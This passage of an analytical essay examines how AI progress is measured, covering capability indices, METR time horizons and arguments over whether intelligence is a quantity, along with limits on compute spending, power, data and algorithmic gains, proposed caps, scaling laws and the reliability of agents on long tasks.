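(Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, and an earlier edition had GPT-4 at 125.8. That would make the first figure 7.6 percent.)

The three ECI rows contain the same information. Subtracting 125.3 from every score gives a growth rate of 300 percent a year, and this choice of zero is no more arbitrary than Epoch's.

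The time horizon is different because its zero isn't arbitrary. It grew about 5.5-fold a year, whether measured in hours or seconds. METR's March 2026 statistical correction would lower this factor, but not below about fivefold.

Still, the ECI and the time horizon agree quite well about what happened. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict a model's horizon from its capability score on their original scale:

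time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For C values of 1.60 and 2.65, the formula gives horizons of 3.8 and 181 minutes, close to METR's 3.5 and 214. Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. When Epoch launched the ECI, each doubling of the horizon went with a gain of about five points. So 7.5 percent and 5.5-fold describe the same advance, and the first figure is smaller because it is a percentage of a measure that behaves like a logarithm.

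Other data give a similar result. *Messier* (2026), which combines AI agents' results from many benchmarks, finds that each additional unit on its capability scale corresponds to a 2.23-fold increase in the time humans need for a task. Two earlier analyses found increases of 2.26-fold and 2.36-fold. The three analyses share some data, so their agreement is mainly a check against calculation errors.

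Exponentiating the ECI turns differences into ratios and removes the arbitrary zero, but the size of a point is still arbitrary, so the result is not a ratio scale. Doubling the number in front of C would turn growth of 5.5-fold a year into about 30-fold, and halving it would give about 2.4-fold. Its value of 3.69 is justified only because Ho and colleagues were trying to match minutes of human work.

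### Has anyone shown that intelligence comes in amounts?

Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, thinks the problem is deeper than the lack of a zero point. He criticizes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who placed successive GPT models at the level of a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler. Both assume that intelligence lies on a single line with distances along it. Brock objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. He doesn't define intelligence himself, and doesn't think he needs to.

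This argument is a century old. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that because intelligence tests produce numbers, people mistake the tests for something like a ruler. A year later the psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, conceded that "intelligence is what the tests test". Brock treats this as conceding the whole argument, but Boring was more optimistic about the tests than his famous line suggests. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, which has a true zero, and concluded that people could measure intelligence roughly though not finely.

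Brock's most precise argument comes from Michell's *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), which defines a quantity as an attribute whose amounts are made up of smaller amounts of the same attribute. These smaller amounts must add up to the same total in any order. This is easy to check for length. If two rods laid end to end exactly match a third, they must still match it after they are swapped. It makes sense to build an instrument to measure an attribute only after the attribute has passed such tests, or indirect ones.

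Michell accuses psychologists of building measuring instruments without first doing the test. They could do this because most had adopted Stevens's loose definition of measurement as the assignment of numerals to things according to a rule. Of 44 psychology books that Michell found in one university library, 39 defined measurement in essentially this way. The ECI meets that definition, but so would any other rule for assigning numbers to models, so meeting it doesn't show that capability is a quantity.

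IQ has the same weakness. A modern IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group, which the testers set at 100. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Epoch AI itself compares the ECI to an IQ test.

The usual defence of IQ starts from Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that children who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI models show the same pattern, which is why a single ECI score predicts so many benchmark results. But correlation alone doesn't show that the tests measure an amount. Tests that record only people's rank in a class could agree perfectly, and adding the ranks would still be meaningless. One ordering also may not suit every kind of mind, since some tasks that are trivial for people are very hard for AI models.

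Someone might still find indirect evidence that intelligence is a quantity. Michell points out that the evidence for treating temperature and density as quantities is entirely indirect, because nobody can combine two temperatures the way they combine two rods. The objection shows only that "intelligence grew by 300 percent" has no agreed meaning today, so the person making the claim has to supply one.

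### Measures that do have a zero

We can give a percentage growth rate for something AI systems do without settling what intelligence is. Even Brock, who attacks careless talk about superintelligence in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), asks people to identify what a machine can accomplish. Accomplishment can be measured in human working time, money or number of workers, all of which have a true zero.

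METR's measure is based on human time, which has a true zero, but a horizon four times as long doesn't mean that the model is four times as capable. The length of the liquid column in a thermometer also has a true zero, yet doubling it doesn't mean that the day is twice as warm.

The clearest measure in terms of money is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Studies that Genewein and colleagues cite found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023, depending on the study. Part of this drop comes from price competition, and all of it could have happened without the best model improving.

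Earnings are a worse choice. According to press reports that Brock cites, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit can grow by 300 percent, but it depends on demand as well as on the product. As Brock says, a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates.

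The number of workers a system matches is perhaps the closest measure to what people mean by "four times as capable". If last year's system translated as many pages a day as ten translators, and this year's translates as many as 40 at the same quality, output has grown by 300 percent. This measure works for tasks where output rises in proportion to the number of workers. It fails in chess, where no number of beginners working together can match a grandmaster, and it gives no value for a task that no team of people can do.

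These measures will grow at different rates, and none has a special claim to be *the* growth rate of capability.

### What survives a change of scale

Some statements about progress don't require a ratio scale. We only need to rank scores to say that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, or to say when a model first passed some threshold. By Epoch's figures, the first model to clearly beat GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. (GPT-5 Pro had scored slightly higher than GPT-5 a month earlier, but the difference was within the margin of error.) Squaring the scores, taking their logarithms or subtracting 125.3 from them would not change that date.

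Statements about speed depend more on the choice of scale. Suppose the best model's ECI rises steadily from 140 to 150 and then to 160. According to Epoch's formula, its expected score on ARC-AGI goes from 25 to 72 to about 96 percent, so progress appears to slow down. If five points double the time horizon, and the horizon is 214 minutes at an ECI of 150, it goes from about 54 minutes to 214 and then to 856, so progress appears to speed up. The same rise in ECI is therefore an acceleration when measured by time horizon but not when measured by ARC-AGI score or ECI, and none of these scales is wrong.

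Bending a scale causes this problem, but shifting or stretching it doesn't. The table shows which claims stay true under each kind of change.

| Claim | Bending the scale but keeping the order | Shifting the zero | Changing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | holds | holds | holds |
| A model clearly passed GPT-5 in November 2025 | holds | holds | holds |
| Progress is accelerating | can fail | holds | holds |
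| Capability grows exponentially | can fail | fails | holds |
| Capability grows by 300 percent a year | can fail | fails | holds |

This makes the evidence for a speed-up in 2024 more useful than any percentage taken from the ECI, provided that the ECI's steps are equal. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain was 1.95 times as large after April 2024. They compare this with the recent speed-up in the time horizon, a factor of about 1.75. The two results are not fully independent, since the ECI tracks the logarithm of the horizon. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

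For forecasting, a threshold is often more useful than a rate. A company deciding whether to hand over a job to AI needs to know when a system will do it reliably, and can find out by testing each new model on that job. Predicting the date in advance is harder, because it means extending a trend line whose shape depends on the scale used to measure capability. Growth of 300 percent a year does have a definite meaning for inputs to AI such as dollars, watts and arithmetic operations, because they have true zeros.

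## How long can spending, chips, power and better algorithms keep growing?

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year because developers spend more on chips every year and each dollar buys more computation. According to Genewein and colleagues, hardware has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on it has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last ten years. Together, these give growth of 3.75-fold a year, close to that of the largest training runs. Including the threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, the basis for their estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

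The 300 percent figure depends mostly on spending, which accounts for about 70 percent of the doublings in training compute (ln 2.5 / ln 3.75 = 0.69). If spending grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year and hardware kept improving at its current rate, training compute would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95, or 95 percent a year.

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The number of researchers needed has therefore grown by 6 or 7 percent a year, compared with 150 percent a year for spending on chips.

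### Where 2.5-fold growth in spending leads

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own many of the data centres in which AI runs. Their capital spending covers buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* put their combined plans for 2026 at $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025. If that spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $1.8 trillion in 2027, $4.5 trillion in 2028, $11 trillion in 2029 and $28 trillion in 2030. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so the four companies would be spending nearly a quarter of that in 2030 and more than all of it in 2032.

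The companies' spending is already growing well below this path. The 77 percent increase in 2026 multiplies it by only 1.77, and 2026 is not an unusually slow year. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, citing The New York Times, puts the four companies' spending at roughly three times its level of two years earlier, or about 1.7-fold growth a year. AI spending may have grown faster than these totals, because the companies also buy warehouses and ordinary servers. But AI's share can't double again, because most of the money already goes to AI.

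Forecasts for 2027 are lower still, with one exception. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* has figures from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the research firm Entext. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) has figures from the market research company TrendForce, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) has figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's. The last column below shows each forecast multiplied by 1.5 to account for better hardware.

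| Forecaster | Spending covered | Growth factor in 2027 | With better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | All AI-related, to $1.4 trillion | almost 2 | almost 3 |
| TrendForce | Nine cloud providers, $957 billion to over $1.5 trillion | at least 1.6 | at least 2.4 |
| Goldman Sachs | Largest cloud companies, to $1.2 trillion | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Moody's | Six US companies, $800 billion to over $1 trillion | at least 1.25 | at least 1.9 |
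| Entext | Largest cloud companies | about 1.25 | about 1.9 |

None of the central figures supports fourfold growth, and the lowest are close to the case in which spending grows 1.3-fold. A single company's spending can still grow much faster. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, about 3.2 times its 2026 figure. This is a second-hand report of a plan, but it shows how the largest training run could grow faster than the industry for a year or two.

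The forecasts for 2028 are weaker. JPMorgan expects spending to level off. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' capital spending to drop to 12 percent that year, and the chief economic adviser of Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10 percent.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because old chips keep working while new ones arrive. Suppose spending has grown 1.77-fold a year for some time, hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, nobody retires any chips, and spending then stops growing. Total computing power would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, and its annual growth would then approach 1.5-fold. A spending plateau in 2028 would therefore slow the growth of computing power used in training runs gradually, over several years.

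### When spending outruns income

The four companies have used up their spare cash, which was the easiest source of growth. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report, their capital spending rose 93 percent to $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the cash from their operations rose 24 percent to $498 billion. That left them about $1 billion after capital spending, down from $144 billion a year earlier.

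The companies already invest all their income, so from here on their spending can outgrow it only if they borrow, sell shares or run down their reserves. If spending grew in step with income, by 24 percent a year, training compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year (1.5 × 1.24 = 1.86). Growth in spending would therefore fall to roughly 1.3-fold a year if the companies kept investing all their income, even without a crash or a loss of faith in AI.

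Borrowing can postpone this. JPMorgan expects AI-focused companies to sell $450 billion of high-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, but thinks debt markets are approaching their capacity at that scale. Bank of America estimates, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and end the year about $163 billion short. Five of them also have $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of its measure of their debt, including $1 trillion in data-centre leases that haven't started. Moody's warns that if cash keeps lagging behind investment, more expensive financing may eventually slow the spending.

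Shareholders have become nervous. The Business Standard editorial *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting third-quarter results. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a November survey in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

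But a collapse in 2027 looks unlikely. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Sean Hwang of Moody's sees little risk of cuts because the companies have already committed much of the money and consider investing too little the greater danger (*Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings*, The Korea Times, 2026). Among customers, none of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large US companies planned to cut the AI budget. This is good evidence that spending will rise, but not that it will rise 2.5-fold, which would require customers' payments to grow at about that rate too.

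Revenue might keep growing quickly for a while. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla, the organisation's director, and Edelman, its head of data and trends, said that AI companies' revenues were growing about threefold a year. They thought it would be incredibly hard to keep tripling but not crazy to expect doubling every year until 2030. They also found it plausible that the world would be spending trillions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. To rise from $725 billion in 2026 to $3 trillion in 2030, spending would have to grow only 1.4-fold a year.

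### Memory, electricity and building time

A shortage of memory limits how fast companies can add AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Samsung and SK hynix couldn't make as much of it in 2026 as the cloud companies wanted, and Hwang thinks those companies would otherwise have invested more. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that buyers have already reserved almost all the AI memory for 2027 and 2028. Supply can still grow in those years, but only about as fast as the manufacturers have planned, even if customers offer to pay more.

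Shortages also reduce the gains in computing power per dollar. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's spending plan to higher memory prices, and that money buys no extra computing power. If scarcity made a complete server 20 percent more expensive, a 1.5-fold improvement in computing power per dollar would shrink to 1.25-fold (1.5 / 1.2). If spending grew 1.5-fold, compute would then grow 1.9-fold instead of 2.3-fold.

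Moving data is another constraint, because a chip can do arithmetic only as fast as data reaches it. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between thousands of linked chips, may come to take more time than the arithmetic. Developers would then use a shrinking share of the operations per second their chips are rated for.

Electricity is harder to buy than chips in some places. Key4biz reports that a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power. Moody's expects the expansion to continue in 2027 despite these shortages, but with American data centres taking longer and costing more than planned.

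JPMorgan expects the industry to build 151 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2031, at a cost of $7 trillion. That averages 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion a year. JPMorgan expects spending of $1.4 trillion in 2027 alone, so its forecast implies hardly any growth in annual spending over the period.

Fourfold growth would need much more than that. If chips did 1.5 times as much arithmetic per unit of energy each year, power use would still have to grow by a factor of 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7, each year for compute to grow fourfold. A one-gigawatt training site would need a successor of about 50 gigawatts after four years. That single site would equal a third of the capacity JPMorgan expects the industry to build in five years. Far larger machines are physically possible, so the obstacle is how quickly people can build power plants, transmission lines and factories.

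The near-term supply of compute is fairly predictable because most data centres take several years to build. They also need the money at the start, so JPMorgan's strategists say that funding raised in 2027 "is really for 2028". Meta will begin leasing two large projects in Texas and Louisiana only in 2028 and 2029. Delays happen even late in the process, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A sudden burst of enthusiasm could therefore add little compute before 2028, and if enthusiasm suddenly faded, owners would probably still complete the many buildings already under construction.

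### Running out of text

More computing power is of little use without data to train on. Developers commonly increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, following a recipe that DeepMind published in 2022. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so fourfold compute requires twice as much text. If compute grew fourfold every year for four years, developers would need 16 times as much text, and people don't write that fast. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Images, audio and especially video may last longer.

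The obvious substitute is text that models write themselves. Repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output makes them stagnate or get worse, according to research that Genewein and colleagues cite. Results are better if the developer first uses compute to improve the output. For example, a model can attempt a problem many times, and the developer can train the next model on only the best attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way. It used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen, and the network was then trained on those moves. Simulations are another source of data, and developers can get more data from them by using more compute.

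These methods use more compute to make up for a shortage of data, which is why Genewein and colleagues think the shortage may slow progress without stopping it. They report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use more compute than training on general text. But selecting the best attempts requires a way to judge them, so the data limit is weak for work that software can check and could be severe for other work.

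### Can fourfold growth last until 2030?

Training compute can outgrow spending for a time if developers run their chips for longer. When Sevilla and Edelman recorded their podcast, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, partly because runs were getting at least 30 percent longer each year. They expected growth to slow within about two years, and estimated that it would be 2.5-fold to threefold a year if runs stopped getting longer.

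Longer runs stop paying because chips and methods improve while the run goes on. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and can't change its equipment or methods after starting. An early start gives more time, but with worse tools. If the effective compute available at the start grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L accumulates an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. For growth of 11.25-fold a year, g is ln 11.25 = 2.42, and the best length is about five months. Sevilla and Edelman considered three to six months reasonable, partly because a model also needs a lot of work after its main training before anyone can sell it.

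Another reserve is the part of each cluster that developers don't use for their largest run. Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 3 model on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. Using all of them would have made the run at most 2.5 times as large, a one-time gain equal to about eight months of growth at fourfold a year.

Sevilla and Edelman expected a slowdown but still thought someone would complete a training run of 10^29 operations by the end of the decade, about a thousand times the size of the largest runs in 2025. A thousandfold increase in five years requires fourfold growth every year, while growth of 2.5-fold to threefold a year would produce only a 100-fold to 240-fold increase. Their two forecasts are compatible if growth stayed near fivefold for a couple of years before slowing, since two years of fivefold growth and three of threefold growth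 would produce a 675-fold increase. The spending forecasts for 2027 now make that path look optimistic, though a developer determined to set a record could still put an unusually large share of its chips into one run.

Genewein and colleagues base their case for growth until at least 2030 partly on investment in power generation and gigawatt-scale data centres. Their case is stronger than it would be on spending alone, because it concerns effective compute, which better algorithms also increase.

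### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary more than those of any other factor. In image recognition, researchers found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell about threefold a year. Studies of language models found similar or somewhat higher rates over a shorter period. Ho and colleagues, whose benchmark index the previous section described, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year for modern models. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious estimate of threefold a year for the efficiency of running finished models.

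With a factor of six instead of three and the other factors unchanged, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year instead of 11-fold. After four years of compounding, the higher estimate would be 16 times the lower one.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the studies use different measures of performance. Many earlier language studies measured how well a model predicts text. Ho and colleagues used problem-solving benchmarks, on which a model can improve a lot with better training data or practice at reasoning, even if its text prediction hardly changes. A sixfold rate on benchmarks and a threefold rate on text prediction could both be right. The measured rate also depends on the reference level of performance. Reaching an old level with little compute is often easier than using compute more efficiently at the frontier, because a small model can learn from a large one's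 answers.

Company statements are a poor guide to how long this growth can last. According to Fitzgerald, Meta told investors that it expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That forecast covers only the cost of running one new product, and engineers can often find large savings in a system that nobody has yet optimised.

The long-run outlook depends heavily on whether algorithms would keep improving if compute growth slowed. They might, because progress has come mostly from many small changes, which Genewein and colleagues contrast with rare breakthroughs like the transformer. Small changes seem less likely to depend on a gigantic cluster. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and an improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so experiments have to grow along with the models. Efficiency gains that come from copying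 larger models would also run out if developers stopped building larger models.

Past data can hardly settle this, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period that the efficiency studies cover. The table below shows how much the answer matters. In the third row, algorithmic progress depends fully on compute growth. When compute doubles half as often, efficiency does too, and the factor of 3 falls to about 1.7.

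| Assumption | Training compute, yearly factor | Effective compute, yearly factor | Years to a thousandfold gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 3.75 | 11 | 2.9 |
| Spending grows 1.3-fold, algorithms unaffected | 1.95 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Spending grows 1.3-fold, algorithms slow with compute | 1.95 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Spending is flat, algorithms unaffected | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

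If algorithms improve independently of compute, effective compute would grow by more than 300 percent a year even with flat spending, and a steep fall in spending growth would delay a thousandfold gain by only about a year. If their improvement depends on compute, the same slowdown would double the wait. Raw training compute is therefore unlikely to keep growing by 300 percent a year for much longer, but effective compute could grow at a similar rate into the 2030s. Neither rate measures how much capability would grow.

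### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and developers could also decide to slow AI before any shortage does. They could pause training, limit its speed or cap the result, with very different effects on growth. A pause delays growth without reducing its later rate. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a one-month pause leaves it 11 percent below the old trend at any later time, and a six-month pause leaves it 50 percent below. These figures overstate the lasting effect, because data centre construction continues during a pause and developers can use the extra capacity to catch up afterwards.

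A speed limit lowers the growth rate. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for one on recursive self-improvement. A cap would go further and limit how capable a system may become. Newton heard several speakers suggest one in October 2026 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials, non-profit leaders and journalists. Depending on where governments set it, a cap could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The conference's rules prevented Newton from naming the speakers, who offered few details, so the report is evidence of a change in mood among insiders more than of a worked-out policy.

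Newton lists several restrictions that regulators could impose. They could restrict the use of the most advanced models in AI research, limit how much compute a system may use or how many copies of itself it may run, or forbid companies to release models above some level of capability. A limit on capability requires a measure that everyone accepts, and the previous section showed how much such measures depend on arbitrary choices. Compute is easier to regulate because inspectors can count chips and operations. Genewein and colleagues include thresholds for training compute among the regulatory tools that governments have adopted or are developing.

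However, a fixed limit on compute would weaken every year as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer who stays exactly at the limit would have 81 times as much effective compute after four years. To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to cut the permitted amount by two thirds every year, and they would eventually be policing training runs that fit on ordinary equipment.

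Enforcement is the weakest part of all these proposals. Newton points out that no single laboratory or country can impose a cap on the others, that the institutions to enforce one don't exist, and that the US government opposes such limits. Genewein and colleagues add that countries that hold back may fall behind others economically and militarily, and that delay also does harm, such as postponing medical advances. They also think a large, visible accident or a credible near miss could change public opinion and the law enough to make further scaling politically impossible while it was still affordable.

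## Does each further fourfold increase in compute buy less?

The best-studied effect of extra compute is on how well a language model predicts text. During its main training, a model repeatedly guesses the next word or fragment of a word. Its *loss* measures how far those guesses are from the real text on average, so a lower loss is better. The loss falls roughly according to a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

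C is training compute. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict with certainty how a stranger's sentence will end. E depends on how unpredictable the text is, so it isn't a ceiling on intelligence. The remaining term, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats the law as an empirical fit over a limited range and warns that the exponent can differ between ranges.

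*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) made the law famous and gave an exponent of about 0.054 for compute. With α = 0.05, quadrupling compute multiplies the reducible error by 4^(−0.05) = 0.933, a cut of about 7 percent. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, which is ten years of fourfold growth. If better algorithms bring the growth in effective compute to tenfold a year, it takes about six years.

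Each fourfold increase in compute removes 7 percent of the remaining reducible error, so the tenth removes only about half as much as the first. Each also requires four times as much compute as the one before. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship", though he accepted that it has held over many orders of magnitude.

The exponent of 0.05 may be too low. Kaplan and colleagues' formula left out E, the irreducible loss, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that this omission can make the exponent look less than half its true size. With α = 0.10, quadrupling compute cuts the reducible loss by 13 percent, and halving it takes about a thousandfold increase, or five years at fourfold a year. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because it includes E, and it can never fall below E. If half the loss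 is irreducible, a quadrupling cuts the total by only about 7 percent.

Better engineering might not change the exponent much. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for models limited by the amount of training text. It does so from how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much extra context helps in guessing the next word. The predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text. If the same is true of the largest models, a better algorithm can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance without increasing the gain from each further quadrupling.

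### How small gains add up

A small fall in error can still make a big difference to what a model can do. Suppose a task has n steps, all of them must succeed, and the model gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing is p^n. The longest task that the model finishes with probability s therefore has

n = ln s / ln p

steps. At 99 percent reliability per step, the model has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, the task can have about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point has made the task ten times as long.

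*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99 to 99.5 percent and then to 99.75 percent, the second gain is half the first, but each gain doubles the length of task the model can finish.

Compounding explains how a benchmark score near 100 percent can hide progress, but it doesn't explain why errors on tasks fell so much faster than errors in predicting text. When errors are rare, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so the error rate must halve for the task length to double. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss does with α = 0.05, quadrupling compute would lengthen tasks by 7 percent, and doubling their length would take ten years, whereas METR's time horizon doubled every seven months. Task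 errors may have fallen faster partly because the loss averages over every word, while success at a task can depend on a few difficult decisions. Developers also train models directly on completing tasks, and the software around the models has improved.

### Testing the arithmetic on language models

Sinha and colleagues tested models on long tasks made of easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan and only had to keep going without a mistake.

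All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below half of its runs correct within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. A model with a steady 99 percent accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do each step. The researchers tested at most four sizes from each model family, too few to fit a scaling law.

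The assumption of independent errors failed in this experiment. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Very large models answered almost perfectly after a long, correct history, but a history full of mistakes still made them worse. This may be because training on text teaches a model to continue patterns, including patterns of errors.

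Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues then gave leading models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning, managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps.

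Adding numbers is an artificial task in which a single mistake counts as failure, and Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. In programming, a person or an AI agent can fix code that fails a test, and the formula is too pessimistic for agents that can recover in this way. After reading transcripts of 63 failed attempts at METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues thought that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

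### Do agents have a half-life?

The same arithmetic works with time in place of steps. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its 50 percent time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed at 25 percent of two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be 19 minutes and its 99 percent horizon 52 seconds.

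This simple model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, and Kwa and colleagues measured it at between a quarter and a sixth. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded at 50 percent of tasks about an hour and a half long and still succeeded at more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would have meant a success rate below 1 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

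In February 2026 Ord abandoned the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had allowed the failure rate to change over time, and the best fit for every model was a rate that fell as the task went on. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than the half-life hypothesis predicts, but worse on short ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such a curve can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have a half-life of 100 minutes, the agent fails 28 percent of 10-minute tasks. But lengthening tasks from 100 to 110 minutes reduces its successes by only 7 percent, because nearly all its successes at those lengths are on tasks with the longer half-life. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within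 every task.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. Requiring two successes should therefore halve the time horizon. Zhao's median estimates for the leading models in METR's data imply that the horizon shrinks by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

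But this conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be tested with this data, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also depends on the choice of tasks. In version 1.1 of METR's data, nine of ten leading models show a rising rate when Zhao includes all tasks, but none does when he keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on. The result might also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than the time people take on them suggests. This explanation seems at least as likely for models that reason, since Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the tendency to build on earlier mistakes.

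This matters most for work that needs high reliability. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data almost equally well, and one gave a 99 percent horizon 20 times shorter than the other. So nobody can say with confidence how long a task today's agents can do with 99 percent reliability, let alone how fast that length is growing.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have also spent compute on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and on letting models reason for longer each time someone uses them. The loss formula covers neither. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

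R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's average reward, such as the share of problems it solves, and R₀ is its value at the start. A is the ceiling for that training method, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. A method that improves quickly at first can have a lower ceiling than one that starts slowly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the experiments took more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. A larger model needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match a smaller one.

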